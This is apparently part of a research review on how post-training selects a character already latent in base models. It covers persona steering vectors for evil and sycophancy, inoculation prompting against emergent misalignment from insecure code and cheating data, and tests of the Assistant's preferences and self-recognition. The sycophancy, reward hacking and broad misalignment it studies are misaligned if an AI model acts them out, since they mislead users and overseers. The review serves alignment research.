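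*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt expressed a belief that contradicted what the model had learned. Base models usually adopted the stated belief at least as often as their chat versions did. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose chat version agreed with the prompt 18.1% more than the base model did. For one small Llama model, which version adopted the belief more often depended on whether the wording varied the speaker's certainty or the source of the speaker's information. A model can sort messages well or accept a claim without inferring anything about the speaker, so neither result can replace the missing experiment, which would give both versions the same first-person statements in the same format and compare the slopes of their learning curves.

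### Trait directions that survive post-training

If post-training selects from characters that a base model already has, traces of those characters should exist before post-training and still work afterwards. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B.

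Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex, placed him in a situation and let the model continue the text. Each trait had two versions of the description, such as one in which Alex wanted to cause harm and one in which he was harmless. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The difference in average activations between the two versions gave the steering direction for that trait.

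The first usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Directions could have existed even earlier, but the method can't find them until a model can write coherent text. Directions from early in pretraining also worked on the finished chat model, for example by making its answers more evil or sycophantic. The direction for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining.

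Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the directions and that post-training only adjusts how strongly they are expressed. But the directions changed during pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Two random directions in so many dimensions would have a similarity close to 0, so the early and late directions are related but far from identical. In a second model, Apertus-8B, directions for evil from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the chat version.

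During post-training, fine-tuning on example responses weakened steering only for impoliteness, DPO weakened it for evil and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning made little further difference. A lower prior on these traits could explain the weaker steering. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of an evil answer by 20. This raises a probability of 10% to 69%, but a probability of 1% to only 17%, so the same steering would seem weaker if post-training had lowered the prior. Alternatively, post-training may have weakened the connection between the steering direction and the words the model writes, which would be a change in the character's behaviour. The researchers measured the effect as a change in a trait score out of 100, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations. They also studied individual traits rather than whole speakers.

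Two other comparisons suggest that post-training strengthens existing structures. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) describes a method that brings out a persona by removing selected parts of a network. On a test of a wealth-seeking persona, the best version of the method scored 66.0% with the base Llama 2 13B and 70.5% with the chat model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the attention heads that make a model agree with a wrong answer. The ten early heads that were strongest in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model. Part of this gap may come from the selection, because heads chosen for being strong in one model tend to look weaker in another.

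### Changing what a training answer implies

According to the persona selection model, unrequested security holes are evidence of a malicious Assistant, so changing the prompts while keeping the answers the same should change what a model learns about the Assistant. Two groups independently developed inoculation prompting, which changes the prompts in this way. During fine-tuning, they add an instruction that requests or describes the unwanted behaviour, and they remove the instruction when they test the model.

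Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, still often in capitals. The researchers then fine-tuned models on insecure code, on answers that cheat at a task, and on odd tastes in art and music. Each dataset caused some broad misalignment, and adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced it in all three cases.

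Marks and colleagues attribute this to what the answers imply about the Assistant. They compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

Tan and colleagues prefer an explanation based on surprise. Training changes a model more when the correct answer is improbable, because the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.05, and training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general.

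For a mixture of speakers, these two explanations are nearly the same. If the instruction has already identified the speaker, the answer barely changes the speakers' probabilities, so training hardly changes their weights. But the surprise explanation is more general, because it also covers habits, such as writing in capitals, that need not involve a different speaker.

In one experiment with named speakers, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that Alice writes in capitals and Bob writes in Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, with either "You are Alice" or "You are Bob" as the instruction. Naming Bob was about as effective as a direct instruction at preventing the model from learning to speak Spanish. Naming Alice was less effective at preventing it from learning to write in capitals. A model's knowledge of a named speaker can therefore change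 what it learns from an answer, though not reliably.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested which instructions work best. In four experiments, the more strongly an instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Both explanations predict this. In a fifth experiment, with the base model Qwen 2 7B, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards. This result would be hard to reconcile with the surprise explanation if the instructions hadn't made cheating more probable at all, but an instruction can make an answer much more probable without making it common enough to appear in a test. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that inoculation instructions often fail to produce the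 harmful trait before training, perhaps because chat models refuse harmful requests.

A third possibility is that the model learns a rule to behave badly only when the instruction is present. If the instruction were just an arbitrary trigger, any instruction would work, but irrelevant ones worked much less well in both groups' experiments. The model may still learn a rule based on the instruction's meaning. Tan and colleagues found that some new instructions about writing code could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, which supports this view and is hard to explain if training had left the Assistant's character unchanged.

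### A coin flip in the user's turn

Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences also affect what a chat model writes in the human's turn. The human offers two tasks, says that a coin flip will decide between them, and stops just before giving the result. In one example, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the human's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, which is a 99% chance of heads if only those two words are counted.

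A repeat of the test used 50 variants, with five tasks the Assistant prefers, five it tends to avoid, and both assignments of heads and tails. The chat model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%, which is correct if the human is reporting a fair coin. Inferring the Assistant's character gives no reason to expect a fair coin to land on the side the Assistant would like.

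Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences. It may have learned to expect stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Or persona leakage may have spread the Assistant's traits to the human character. The last two explanations are consistent with the model predicting what characters would write, but not with post-training affecting only one character.

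The effect has limits. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, the model treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model might. They say such continuations are typical, but that chat models strongly resist writing some extremely harmful text even outside a conversation. A general tendency to avoid harmful text could also have affected the coin flips, because one outcome led towards a harmful task.

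*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that represents how much the Assistant likes a task. With the ordinary Assistant, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil character, the direction became strongly active for phishing. The direction therefore represents the preferences of whichever character the model is playing, which makes a fixed preference of the network less likely, at least for this direction. A more direct test would be to repeat the coin flip with an evil Assistant. If the Assistant's traits leak into the human's words, the coin should now favour the harmful task, but if the network has its own fixed preference, the result should stay the same.

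### What appears only after post-training

Researchers can also look for features that a chat model has and its base model lacks. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its chat version too, which suggests that most features remain after chat training. They also describe work by Lu and colleagues on a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

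Chat models have some features that base models lack, but in one study that Marks and colleagues cite, these made up under 1% of the total. They often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions or the markers of the chat format. Some, such as those for the markers, are easy to reconcile with speaker selection, because a model has to learn what a new marker means. But a count of features doesn't measure their importance, and a single feature for refusal could affect a large share of conversations. Marks and colleagues don't know whether the new features extend the Assistant's character or represent something that the model learned from scratch. They add that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are.

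Another difference is that chat models are more confident after text they wrote themselves. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B was about equally confident after its chat version's answers and after other models' answers, so the chat version's answers weren't simply easier to predict.

The Olmo 3 32B base model showed almost none of this difference. After fine-tuning on example responses, the model was less uncertain after its own text, but only in the Assistant's turn. DPO extended the effect to the user's turn and to text without chat formatting, and reinforcement learning made it larger. Fine-tuning and DPO both used examples prepared in advance, so the model didn't need to train on its own output to develop the effect.

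A narrower prior could account for part of this. A model that is almost certain that the Assistant is speaking should predict the Assistant's turn more confidently. But this wouldn't explain why it matters so much which model wrote the answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* suggests that training makes the Assistant's words more predictable, and that a run of unsurprising words then lowers the model's uncertainty further. The base model also became more confident after a run of unsurprising words, so post-training may have amplified an existing process. Either way, post-training changed the model's predictions for the Assistant as well as the probability that the Assistant is speaking.

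### Judging who wrote a text

A model that infers who is speaking should also be able to judge whether a given speaker wrote a text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* tested this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 22 roles, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. In each role, the model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. The researcher then showed every summary to the model in each role, and once without a role, and asked whether it had written the text.

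For every set of summaries, the role that wrote them was the most likely to claim them. Many of the other judgements were asymmetric. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 97%, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 30%.

Unequal percentages don't by themselves contradict Bayesian inference. The evidence for a pirate over a dragon in the pirate's text can differ in size from the evidence for a dragon over a pirate in the dragon's text. But if the model compares its current role $e$ with the true writer $g$, it should use the same rule for every pair:

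$$\log \frac{p(\text{text} \mid e)}{p(\text{text} \mid g)}$$

The experiment tested an approximate version of this rule, which replaced each log probability with the model's average uncertainty while reading the text in a given role. If the model is much less certain in role $e$ than in role $g$, it should deny having written the text as $e$. The approximation worked for roles similar to the Assistant, with a correlation of −0.81 for the professor and −0.76 for the librarian. It had no predictive value for distinctive roles such as the pirate and the dragon.

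A different comparison worked better for the distinctive roles. In these roles, the model tended to claim a text as its own, whoever had written it, if it was more certain reading the text in that role than as the Assistant. The researcher tried each of the other roles as the standard in place of the Assistant. The Assistant was among the best three of 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive roles, but it was a poor standard for roles similar to itself. Choosing between two rules based on a role's distance from the Assistant gave only moderately accurate predictions for roles left out of the analysis, with a correlation of 0.47.

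*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* offers a Bayesian explanation but doesn't test it. It proposes that a role prompt shifts the model's activations away from their usual Assistant state. The model can therefore compare its current role with the Assistant, but has no similar access to a third character that the prompt doesn't mention.

A high prior for the Assistant wouldn't by itself produce this pattern. Suppose a summary has 30 words, and each word's log-probability is on average 0.5 nats higher for the pirate than for the Assistant. The total difference is 15 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 million. A reader who considered all 23 candidates would favour the pirate over the Assistant even if the pirate's prior were a million times smaller. If the explanation is right, the model compares only two speakers when it should consider many.

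The pattern might also have a cause other than comparing speakers. Uncertainty while reading isn't the same as the probability of the words, and the model confidently predicted famous passages that it correctly denied having written. When playing a distinctive role, the model might claim any text that sounds unlike the Assistant, but then it should have claimed most of the pirate's summaries when playing the dragon. Post-training may also have changed how the model plays each role, for example by leaving some of the Assistant's style in all of them. Repeating the experiment on the base model would help separate these explanations, but earlier studies found that base models can't identify their own writing when asked, so their answers might not be informative.
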